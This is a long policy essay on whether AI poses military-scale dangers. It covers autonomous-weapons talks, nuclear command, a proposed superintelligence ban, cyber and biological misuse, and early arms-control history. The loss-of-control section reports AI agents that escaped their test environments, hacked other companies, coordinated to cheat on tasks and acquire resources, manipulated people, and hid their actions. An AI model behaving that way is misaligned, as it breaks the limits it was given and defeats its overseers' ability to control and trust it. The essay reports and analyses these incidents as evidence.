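Overnight on Friday the majority made one concession after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still called on countries to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both the phrase and the word had been removed, and the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

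JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explained that the experts will now work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Swiss officials, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss are right that the experts can now draft an actual agreement. But Russia can still veto the draft and its legal status, so it could refuse a treaty in 2028 as easily as it did this time.

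#### Who resisted, and why

Diplomats who talked to the Guardian mostly blamed Russia. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, they accused the Russian delegation of deliberately using up time and said the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. The Americans still opposed a binding treaty. They preferred voluntary norms and wanted five years to settle on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that governments can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

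Both countries argue that existing law is enough (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever the weapon. But those duties require judgement about a particular attack at a particular moment. Nobody can make that judgement before a weapon strikes without knowing which target it will select and who will be nearby. Existing law does not settle how much an operator must know beforehand, which is why most governments want a new text.

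China was more flexible than in the Assembly. Bot Mutiny listed it, with Iran, among the countries willing to consider a protocol. This may have been a small concession. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, China described the weapons it considered unacceptable as lethal, indiscriminate, free of human intervention throughout a mission, impossible to stop once launched, and able to evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all of those features to be banned, any weapon that can be stopped after launch would fall outside the ban.

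Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the countries that favoured a non-binding agreement, according to the same summary. It also included France and Germany, although Bot Mutiny had reported two weeks earlier that both had joined the Irish call for a strict mandate. They may have softened their position in Geneva, or the Guardian and Bot Mutiny may have described different parts of it.

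The British government says humans must always keep control of AI, but it has just resisted a binding rule on human control of weapons. That will make it harder to persuade other countries that it takes this principle seriously, even though British diplomats could rightly reply that weapons and frontier models need different rules.

The treaty's supporters could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves or through the General Assembly, where one country cannot stop them. Løvold thinks they must. They would probably get a stronger text sooner, but without Russia and probably without the United States.

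### The REAIM summits

Governments have also sought non-binding commitments on military AI through a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first in The Hague in February 2023, and the ICRC welcomed it as evidence of an appetite for political action. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's call to use military AI responsibly. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

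At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined. The text listed 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. None was legally binding, and governments needed to share information about their oversight only where it suited their national security.

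This record weakens the common argument that a voluntary agreement will attract more signatures. REAIM was not binding, and it still lost the support of both leading powers. Burnham's compact could face the same problem. However, the United States and China had both signed in 2023, and the understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026 suggests that they are more willing to agree to human control with each other than at a conference.

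### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states rely on a chain of systems that detect an attack, inform leaders, carry orders and confirm that they are genuine. AI could help at each step, for example by spotting a missile launch faster than an analyst or listing a president's options within seconds. It could also misinform the people in charge, which is a more likely danger than a machine that launches by itself. Klare reports that former military officials are among the experts who fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" such a system and lead to a hasty launch.

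Most governments that raise this issue want a rule that people must stay in control of these systems, rather than a ban on using AI in them. In the December 2025 resolution, the General Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that contain AI. That demand covers much more than the final order to fire, which Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed to leave to humans. It would also apply to an early-warning system whose operators can no longer tell why it raised an alarm.

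Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The British and French votes are surprising because in 2022 both countries, along with the United States, had promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. They may have disliked the demand's breadth or its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, since it seems unlikely that they wanted to let machines make any of these decisions.

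A year later, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons repeated the demand. They called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of building AI into command systems, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

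The call has moral weight, but the governments making it give up nothing, because none of them has nuclear weapons. The nuclear ban treaty, which entered into force in 2021, shows the limits of negotiating without the major powers. It prohibits everything its supporters wanted it to, but it binds no country that has nuclear weapons.

Five nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, belong to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its meetings are a better place to seek such a promise, but its 2026 review conference did not produce one. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the links between AI and nuclear weapons, despite the growing debate about AI's dangers.

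### A ban on superintelligence

The boldest demand is that governments ban anyone from building superintelligence. In Britain, its best-known advocates include Des Browne, a Labour politician who was defence secretary from 2006 to 2008. As he retired from the House of Lords, he made his case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary that RUSI, a British defence think tank, published as his own view.

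#### Browne's argument

Browne spent much of his career on nuclear risks and once thought nuclear war was the greatest danger to humanity. He now considers superintelligence "a threat analogous in scale". He points out that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down.

He also recalls that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. In Browne's view, AI scientists are now reporting the opposite, that they see no way to control systems more intelligent than people. The comparison is good on the burden of proof, since the physicists checked first, but less exact on the science. They could calculate how a known reaction would behave, while nobody can yet calculate what a superintelligent system would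 do, so its danger is harder both to prove and to rule out.

Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries to prohibit it everywhere. Before writing the commentary, he signed a public call for a prohibition with more than 800 other prominent people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The prohibition would be a moratorium, lasting until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and there was widespread public consent. Meeting those conditions might take decades.

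#### What exactly would the law forbid?

A ban on superintelligence would not affect medical software, translation or most other AI. Defining when a developer must stop would be hard, because nobody has agreed how to recognise superintelligence in a laboratory. A limit on training compute would be clear, but better methods could let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Limits based on tests of ability would track the danger more closely, but a company can test only a model that it has at least partly built. Governments could instead restrict recursive self-improvement, but they would then have to decide how much AI research an AI system may do.

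Any of these definitions would catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, so Browne's proposal needs the kind of technical standards that AISI is writing. The problem is not a reason to give up on a ban, because lawmakers accept it with other technologies.

#### Who supports it

Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that more than 125 British lawmakers back ControlAI's campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. They include Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords, who leads the campaign. Recognition would be a much weaker measure than Browne's ban. Berger also wants large investments in British AI and "guardrails", and she thinks global regulation must be the goal, though it would be difficult.

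Recent events have helped the campaigners. Ahmed cites reports that the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. This is good evidence that a leading developer can lose track of a system that is nowhere near superintelligent. It is weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to escape, or whether developers could learn to contain one before building it.

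None of Burnham's four principles explicitly bans superintelligence. ControlAI is also working in Germany, Canada and the United States. In July, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. A power to switch off a dangerous system would be useful, but unlike a prohibition, it would let developers build the system first.

The American and Chinese positions leave little room for a ban. The White House accord sets no upper limit on what companies build, and China's new AI organisation comes with an assurance against "unnecessary" limits. A coalition could start by asking Beijing whether it considers a limit on superintelligence necessary.

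### Would a ban bind only the scrupulous?

Opponents of binding limits fear that law-abiding countries would obey them while their rivals cheated or stayed outside. At the REAIM summit in Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by showing restraint but each is afraid to go first. The fear has changed policy before. ThePrint noted that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because they feel threatened by Russia.

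The strength of the objection depends on how much a cheater would gain, and with autonomous weapons the gain could be considerable. If one army used drones that hunted soldiers without needing a radio link that an enemy could jam, and the other army obeyed a ban on them, the second would be at a disadvantage. Supporters can reply that the two-part approach would still let the second army use autonomous defences against those drones, and autonomous weapons against vehicles. Ukraine has more to lose from a one-sided rule than almost any other country, yet Bot Mutiny listed it among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Its position is a serious answer to the claim that only countries at peace can accept such rules.

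Browne gives a different reply for superintelligence. No state, he argues, has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so even an unscrupulous government should want the ban. This is right if that government expects to lose control. Suppose, though, that it thinks it has a probability *p* of keeping control and gaining a benefit *G*, and otherwise suffers a loss *L*. It will be tempted to cheat when

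*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

If the loss is ten times the benefit, cheating looks worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 91%. Browne would say that extinction is far worse than ten times any benefit, which moves the threshold closer to 100%. But governments and companies can be very confident in their own engineers. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway has a further reason to cheat, because its own restraint would no longer prevent the disaster. Browne's coalition would therefore need to convince Washington and Beijing that control is unlikely, and give each a way to verify that the other had stopped.

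The objection is weakest for nuclear command. Britain loses very little by keeping people in charge of its nuclear weapons, even if Russia does not, because British submarines could still retaliate after an attack. Automation might save a few minutes, but it would add the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Britain could therefore accept a binding rule on human control of nuclear command without waiting for Russia, and its first step could be to stop voting against such a rule at the UN.

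## Is the danger military in scale?

Officials who compare AI to nuclear weapons often make four claims at once. They fear that AI in weapons and command systems will make wars deadlier or start them by mistake, and that states, criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also fear that developers will lose control of their systems, or that one country will gain so much power from AI that its rivals feel they must act first. Evidence for one claim often does little to support the others, and each danger needs different rules.

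So far, only the military use of AI has a plausible link to large numbers of deaths. A biological weapon or a loss of control could kill far more people than the Hiroshima bomb did, but the evidence for both covers only the early steps toward such an event. The evidence on cyberattacks is better, but their victims have mostly lost time and money.

*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers who might do harm, what they want and what they are able to do. Vulnerability means the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence means the damage that would follow. Because the terms are multiplied, risk stays the same if attackers' abilities double while defenders' weaknesses halve. Most of the evidence that officials cited in 2026 is about what AI can do, which is only one part of threat.

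### AI in weapons and command systems

The United States used AI to help choose targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause of that strike is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attributed it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part Claude had played, if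 any.

Minab is the gravest example of harm that may have come from military AI, but nobody has shown that the strike depended on AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and picked the wrong building. AI's clearer effect is to speed up targeting. If planners choose the wrong target 1% of the time, going from 100 strikes to 1,000 raises the number of mistakes from one to ten. Officers who approve ten times as many strikes in a day also have less time to check each one.

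This kind of error would probably have to involve nuclear weapons to reach the scale of Hiroshima. Daryl Kimball describes how it could in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). AI shortens the time for human judgement, and a computer may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out the more imaginative ways to calm a crisis. Commanders may also trust the machine over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Or autonomous weapons might hit a site connected with an enemy's nuclear forces, and the enemy might retaliate with its remaining nuclear forces. Kimball writes that India attacked such infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so nuclear retaliation for such an attack is far from automatic.

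False alarms are much older than AI. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the computer was wrong. An officer who had spent years with a system that was nearly always right might have believed it. But a false alarm from an AI system would still have to get past other sensors, other officers and a national leader before anyone launched a missile. Those safeguards make such a disaster improbable, though nobody outside the nuclear-armed governments can say how improbable.

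### Misuse by states, criminals and terrorists

#### Cyberattacks

A hacker has to find a weakness, get in, move through the network to something valuable and do the damage before defenders notice. AI can speed up each step, and it lets one person attack many organisations at once. To kill on a military scale, such an attack would have to shut down hospitals, water or electricity over a wide area and keep them down.

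AI systems can now do much of the work of hacking. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations defend their networks, called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised them to put fewer systems on the open internet.

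The day before, Andy Burnham gave MPs a figure that is harder to interpret. He said that more AI-assisted attacks took place in November than in the previous six months combined. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) specifies that these were attacks reported to the NCSC. November's total was therefore more than six times the monthly average from May to October. But Burnham gave no absolute numbers, so the comparison could mean seven attacks against six or 700 against 600.

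The count also depends on victims noticing that an attacker used AI and telling the NCSC, and they may have become more likely to do both during a month of warnings and headlines. It also counts a small theft the same as an attack that closes a hospital. The figure is good evidence that more attackers are using AI, or at least that more victims think so, but poor evidence that the damage has grown sixfold.

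The NCSC's explanation for the rise in AI-driven attacks is less dramatic than Burnham's. The agency had seen "a marked rise" since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, but none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with ready-made hacking software that security firms had designed to test their clients' defences. One such package, Artex, was getting most of the attention. The NCSC said the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave the typical attacker no new abilities.

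Those attackers were not using the two models that solved AISI's test. The gap between those two models and the ones the attackers used is somewhat reassuring for now, but it will close if cheap open-weight models catch up. An attacker who can find new flaws is much harder to stop than one who relies on known ones, because defenders can't patch flaws they don't know about.

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November gives some idea of the harm so far. Officials took online benefits and pensions services down as a precaution, but payments continued, and the department found no evidence that customers had lost data. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that the government had not named a suspect or explained whether AI had helped human hackers or run the attack itself. Officials inferred the use of AI from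 the "speed and nature" of the attack.

The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Hostile states are already behind three quarters of the cyberattacks on that infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. By 2028, attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

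The argument is weakest where it moves from disruption to mass death. When Russian hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, engineers switched it back on by hand within hours. States that could do lasting damage also have to fear retaliation, and criminals want their victims alive and able to pay. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals. Cyberattacks come closest to military scale in a war, though, when a hostile state might want to do as much damage as it could. An AI that could attack thousands of water plants and substations at once would leave too few engineers to repair them by hand.

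#### Biological weapons

Biological weapons could kill millions of people without a war. In a speech on 13 October, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, ranked them first among his concerns about the misuse of AI. He feared that terrorists could use AI to develop them and even to create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). An infectious pathogen would spread without further help from the attacker, so one successful attack could do more harm than many bombs.

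*MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reported that McCallum also said this had not happened yet. MI5 has found terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. In the same speech, he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. Its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give ministers one agreed assessment instead of competing views from different departments. The new centre is better evidence that the government did not yet have an agreed view of the danger than that the danger is serious, though it is sometimes cited as proof of its seriousness.

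To make a biological weapon, a group must choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it, keep it alive and spread it. AI helps most with the knowledge needed for the early stages. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, but a good protocol does not provide practical skill or a supply of the pathogen. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers. In her view, AI "amplifies expertise that is already there", so the more immediate worry is well-resourced groups and states.

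The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard the later stages are. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo without killing anyone, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. With a good AI model, the cult might have caught that mistake. This is Lentzos's point about amplified expertise, and it is a reason to worry more about a group with Aum's resources than about a lone amateur with a chatbot.

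### Loss of control

To cause mass harm, an AI system outside human control would have to get off its operators' computers, survive attempts to shut it down and then do great damage, perhaps with the cyberattacks and pathogens that worry the NCSC and MI5. The House of Lords Library calls the pathways to loss of control theoretical and their likelihood and impact uncertain, but in 2026 an AI system did get off its operators' computers.

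#### The agents that escaped

According to a timeline by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI agents at OpenAI began escaping their test environments onto the internet in May. By July they were hacking other companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In a similar incident, an Anthropic model manipulated people instead of breaking into computers. OpenAI disclosed its incident at the end of July, and in August an investigation by the evaluator METR showed it was much worse than the first announcements implied.

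Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a bestseller arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they are hardly neutral, but OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published their own accounts of the incident. The agents also left an unusually good record. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how they exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing and often wrote out their reasoning. The agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to obtain resources and internet access.

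When MPs asked in October whether there had been other cases, an OpenAI witness replied "I cannot assure the committee", and said more might come to light. AISI has seen similar behaviour in its own tests. Eastern Eye reported that models had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden their actions, all without being told to.

These incidents are the best evidence in the debate that something new is happening. Ordinary software does not work out how to leave a test and then recruit other programs to help. But as far as anyone can tell, the agents were acting to get better results on their tasks, not to gain power for its own sake. Nobody died, and the companies could still switch the systems off once they noticed, because the agents depended on computing power that the companies controlled. Poor containment also explains part of what happened, and companies can improve it.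 An agent that kept running after its developer had tried hard to stop it would be much stronger evidence of a military-scale danger.

#### The AISI letter

The British government bases much of its case on a four-page letter that AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to Burnham on 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that they believe AI capabilities could outpace human oversight, "though remain highly uncertain". Burnham read that phrase out to MPs, but some headlines left it out.

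AISI's measurements support the first half of that warning, about capabilities. AISI estimates how long a cyber task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that models can complete alone. That length was doubling every eight months, nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months, more than a fivefold increase in a year, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. The UN scientific panel's estimate for software work is close to AISI's, and this agreement matters because the panel's members come from many countries, including some with no stake in British policy.

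AISI has no similar measurement for oversight. The Straits Times quoted the directors as finding "significant limitations" in current safety techniques. The lack of reliable evidence that those techniques will work on stronger systems is a good reason for caution, but it is not enough to estimate how likely they are to fail. The directors were even vaguer about the consequences, writing of "potentially significant consequences for harm", which could equally describe serious disruption to hospitals' computer systems or a war.

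Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. His estimate is a personal judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. But even if the chance of human extinction were a thousandth of that figure, or 0.01%, the expected deaths would be about 800,000, several times the toll at Hiroshima. Sceptics reply that the same arithmetic would justify almost any policy against almost any imaginable disaster. They are right that a made-up probability proves nothing, but the escapes of 2026 give people something to reason from besides intuition.

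### A sudden shift in the balance of power

AI could also lead to war without anyone misusing it or losing control of it. If one country's AI began to improve itself quickly, that country might learn to disable an enemy's command networks or track its submarines, which many nuclear powers rely on to survive a first strike. It could then threaten or attack rivals that could not respond effectively. A rival that expected this might sabotage or bomb the data centres first. Israel did something similar in 1981, when it destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before Iraq had made any weapon with it.

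The evidence here is mostly statements by people who work on the technology. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments that people directed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter claiming that full automation of AI research was close and would pose serious risks, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to prepare to control the pace of this automation through international coordination. Anthropic had called for a "brake pedal" in June, according to *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026).

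Over a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for a way to slow the companies down. The companies have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful, but that does not easily explain the request. These employees know more than outsiders about how much of the work AI already does, but they know much less about war. Most of what they say is about how fast AI could improve. To gain a military advantage, an army also has to turn a discovery into equipment, manufacture it, train people to use it and trust it in battle.

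Being the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 did not give the United States control of events. The Soviet Union still blockaded Berlin in 1948. America's lead over China in AI is much smaller, about eight months by Chris McGuire's estimate. The more realistic danger may be that a government wrongly believes its rival is about to pull ahead. If officials in Beijing read that American laboratories are close to automating research and cannot check whether this is true, they have some reason to assume the worst.

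### How far the Hiroshima comparison holds

The US atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of that year. No AI incident has killed nearly as many. Yvette Cooper used the comparison to argue about timing, and governments can sensibly try to prevent a disaster before it happens. But people who hear "Hiroshima" will picture a single, unmistakable event, which AI might never cause.

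The harm could instead build up gradually. A hundred attacks on hospitals over two years might kill more people than one spectacular attack, through delayed operations and missed test results, without any single event that changed world opinion. It might also be unclear who was responsible. President Truman announced within hours that the United States had bombed Hiroshima, whereas Britain had still named no suspect several days after the attack on its pensions ministry. If governments blamed each other for a disaster, the major powers might become less willing to negotiate.

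On balance, this difference strengthens Cooper's case, because if AI is unlikely to cause the kind of catastrophe that unites governments, waiting for one is an even worse plan than she suggested.

AI is also far more useful to civilians than a bomb is. The ability that lets a model break into a network also lets it find and repair the flaw first. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn. Civilians would lose little from a ban on nuclear explosives, but a similar ban on AI that can hack would take away some of the best tools for stopping hackers.

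Private companies own AI technology, whereas in 1945 the American government owned every atomic bomb in the world and knew where each one was. As of 2026, the British government has to ask for access to the models it fears, and Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest one from AISI. Diplomats who negotiate over AI will therefore make promises about systems that their governments do not control and may not have seen.

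Research on dangerous pathogens is a closer comparison. Many private and university laboratories do this research, which produces vaccines as well as hazards. A pathogen released by accident could spread worldwide, and governments might never agree on where it came from, just as they still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. That pandemic killed millions of people, so the comparison is not reassuring. But it suggests that incident reporting and laboratory safety deserve at least as much attention as limits on weapons.

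### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics think AI is mostly hype, which the Federation of American Scientists calls the "mirage" view. This view has become hard to defend for frontier models now that they can solve AISI's hardest hacking test. A better argument is that AI is powerful but comparable to electricity or the steam engine. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, gave this view its name in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

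On this view, how people use a model matters more than what it can do in a laboratory, and organisations change slowly. An AI that could run a power station still needs someone to connect it to one, and regulators, insurers and managers will want a say in that decision. Society also has defences that do not depend on the model behaving well. Banks can block suspicious payments, software firms can repair flaws, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who is ordering what. If these defences work, a criminal with a highly capable AI will still fail at a later step.

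Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this account. The NCSC described attackers using old weaknesses, and it still advised doing the basics well. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because organisations had tolerated their vulnerabilities for too long. Pensions kept arriving after the November attack. The escaped agents did limited damage, and outside experts investigated. A sceptic could add that talk of Hiroshima encourages secrecy and military control, and gives rival governments a reason to race.

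The most convincing reply is about speed. Ordinary institutions can contain a new danger if they have time to adapt, but the British government has admitted that it is not adapting fast enough. Martin reported that when ministers launched a plan for the government's own cybersecurity in January, they conceded that the previous approach had failed and that they could not protect every public body from known flaws by 2030. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling, even at the slower rate of every eight months, it will be about 25 times greater by the start of 2030. Defenders will have better AI too, but hospitals will still need money to replace the old computers in which it finds flaws.

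Institutions also usually learn from failure. Aviation became safe because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. That method works badly for a danger whose first full-scale example might be an engineered pandemic. The method also depends on people hearing about smaller failures. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of a House of Commons committee had to ask the government what reporting requirements covered incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

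It is also uncertain whether AI will remain a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity works well as long as people decide what the technology is for. It fails if AI systems can coordinate to escape containment, which electricity cannot do. McCallum similarly said that people have no historical experience of "an actor which is smarter than we are". The agents of 2026 were not smarter than their developers in general, but they were clever enough to surprise them, which someone holding the normal-technology view would not have expected.

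Sceptics can still reasonably argue that, even if the danger is growing quickly, a government can reduce it by replacing old computers and screening DNA orders, without waiting for the United States and China to agree. This is right for cyberattacks and, to a lesser extent, for biological weapons, where an international agreement would supplement domestic measures. The argument is much less convincing for loss of control, because no amount of British spending on defences would stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou from building a system it could not control.

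### Evidence that would change minds

A sceptic should reconsider if attackers used AI to find unknown flaws and kept a national power grid or hospital network down for weeks. A controlled experiment in which AI helped untrained people carry out the hard laboratory stages of making a pathogen, using a harmless substitute, would also be strong evidence. So would an agent that survived a determined attempt to shut it down by copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. AISI already tests simplified versions of that skill. A sceptic about recursive self-improvement could watch how fast companies improve their models when AI does most of the research, and whether the pace rises as people do less of it.

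Officials who fear a catastrophe should worry less if models grew several times more capable over the next two years while deaths, outages and financial losses from AI-assisted attacks stayed flat. They should also worry less if developers showed that their control methods worked on more capable models, in tests where outside experts tried hard to defeat them. Fewer escapes would be encouraging only if outsiders were looking for them, since OpenAI missed one for a week.

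Governments that act early will have spent money and slowed some useful research if the sceptics are right, but if the sceptics are wrong, it might take the disaster itself to persuade them. Governments therefore need to collect evidence on the smaller events that would come first. The NCSC could begin by publishing how many AI-assisted attacks it counts each month, how it decides that AI was involved, and how long the victims' services were down.

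## Does the history of arms control support agreeing early?

Yvette Cooper and Chris McGuire draw opposite conclusions from the nuclear age. Cooper wrote that governments reached agreement on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima, so agreeing on AI before a disaster would be new and better. McGuire wants the United States to widen its lead over China before bargaining. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, he argues that rivals accept limits on a strategic technology only when they are equals or when one of them has concluded that it cannot win. If he is right, Britain is asking for its agreement too soon.

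### The plan to take the bomb out of national hands

A few people tried to act before Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over it. Bohr thought he had influenced Roosevelt, but Roosevelt was mostly left wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

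The most detailed American plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the committee, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its expert consultants. They first tried to design an inspection system, but the report concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard as long as countries ran their own atomic industries. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what a government meant to do with them.

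The consultants proposed international ownership instead. A UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do research and run power stations, using fuel that the agency had treated to make it useless for bombs. Nobody can do this, though experts then thought it possible. Cheating would be much easier to spot, because any uranium mine outside the agency's control would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The agency would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

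The United States would lose its monopoly on the bomb, but the consultants thought that monopoly would "inevitably disappear" anyway.

Harry Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international agency but gave private companies more of the mining and refining, and he added penalties. The Acheson-Lilienthal group had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch insisted on swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working.

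#### Why Moscow refused

The Soviet Union objected above all to the order of the steps. It would have to reveal its uranium deposits near the beginning, while the United States would give up its bombs at the end and could abandon the process before then. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviets had only two bargaining chips, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies. The plan asked them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The United States could also use the inspectors' reports to choose targets for an attack, and it and its allies dominated the UN in 1946. The US Navy tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll seventeen days after Baruch's speech.

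Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm first and rely on Soviet courts. Moscow later made a small concession. That November, Stalin approved a proposal for "special inspection bodies", according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but they would have belonged to the Security Council system, where he had a veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the proposals from going further.

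Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. One of those causes would also be a problem for an AI agreement. No inspections would have satisfied both sides, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack.

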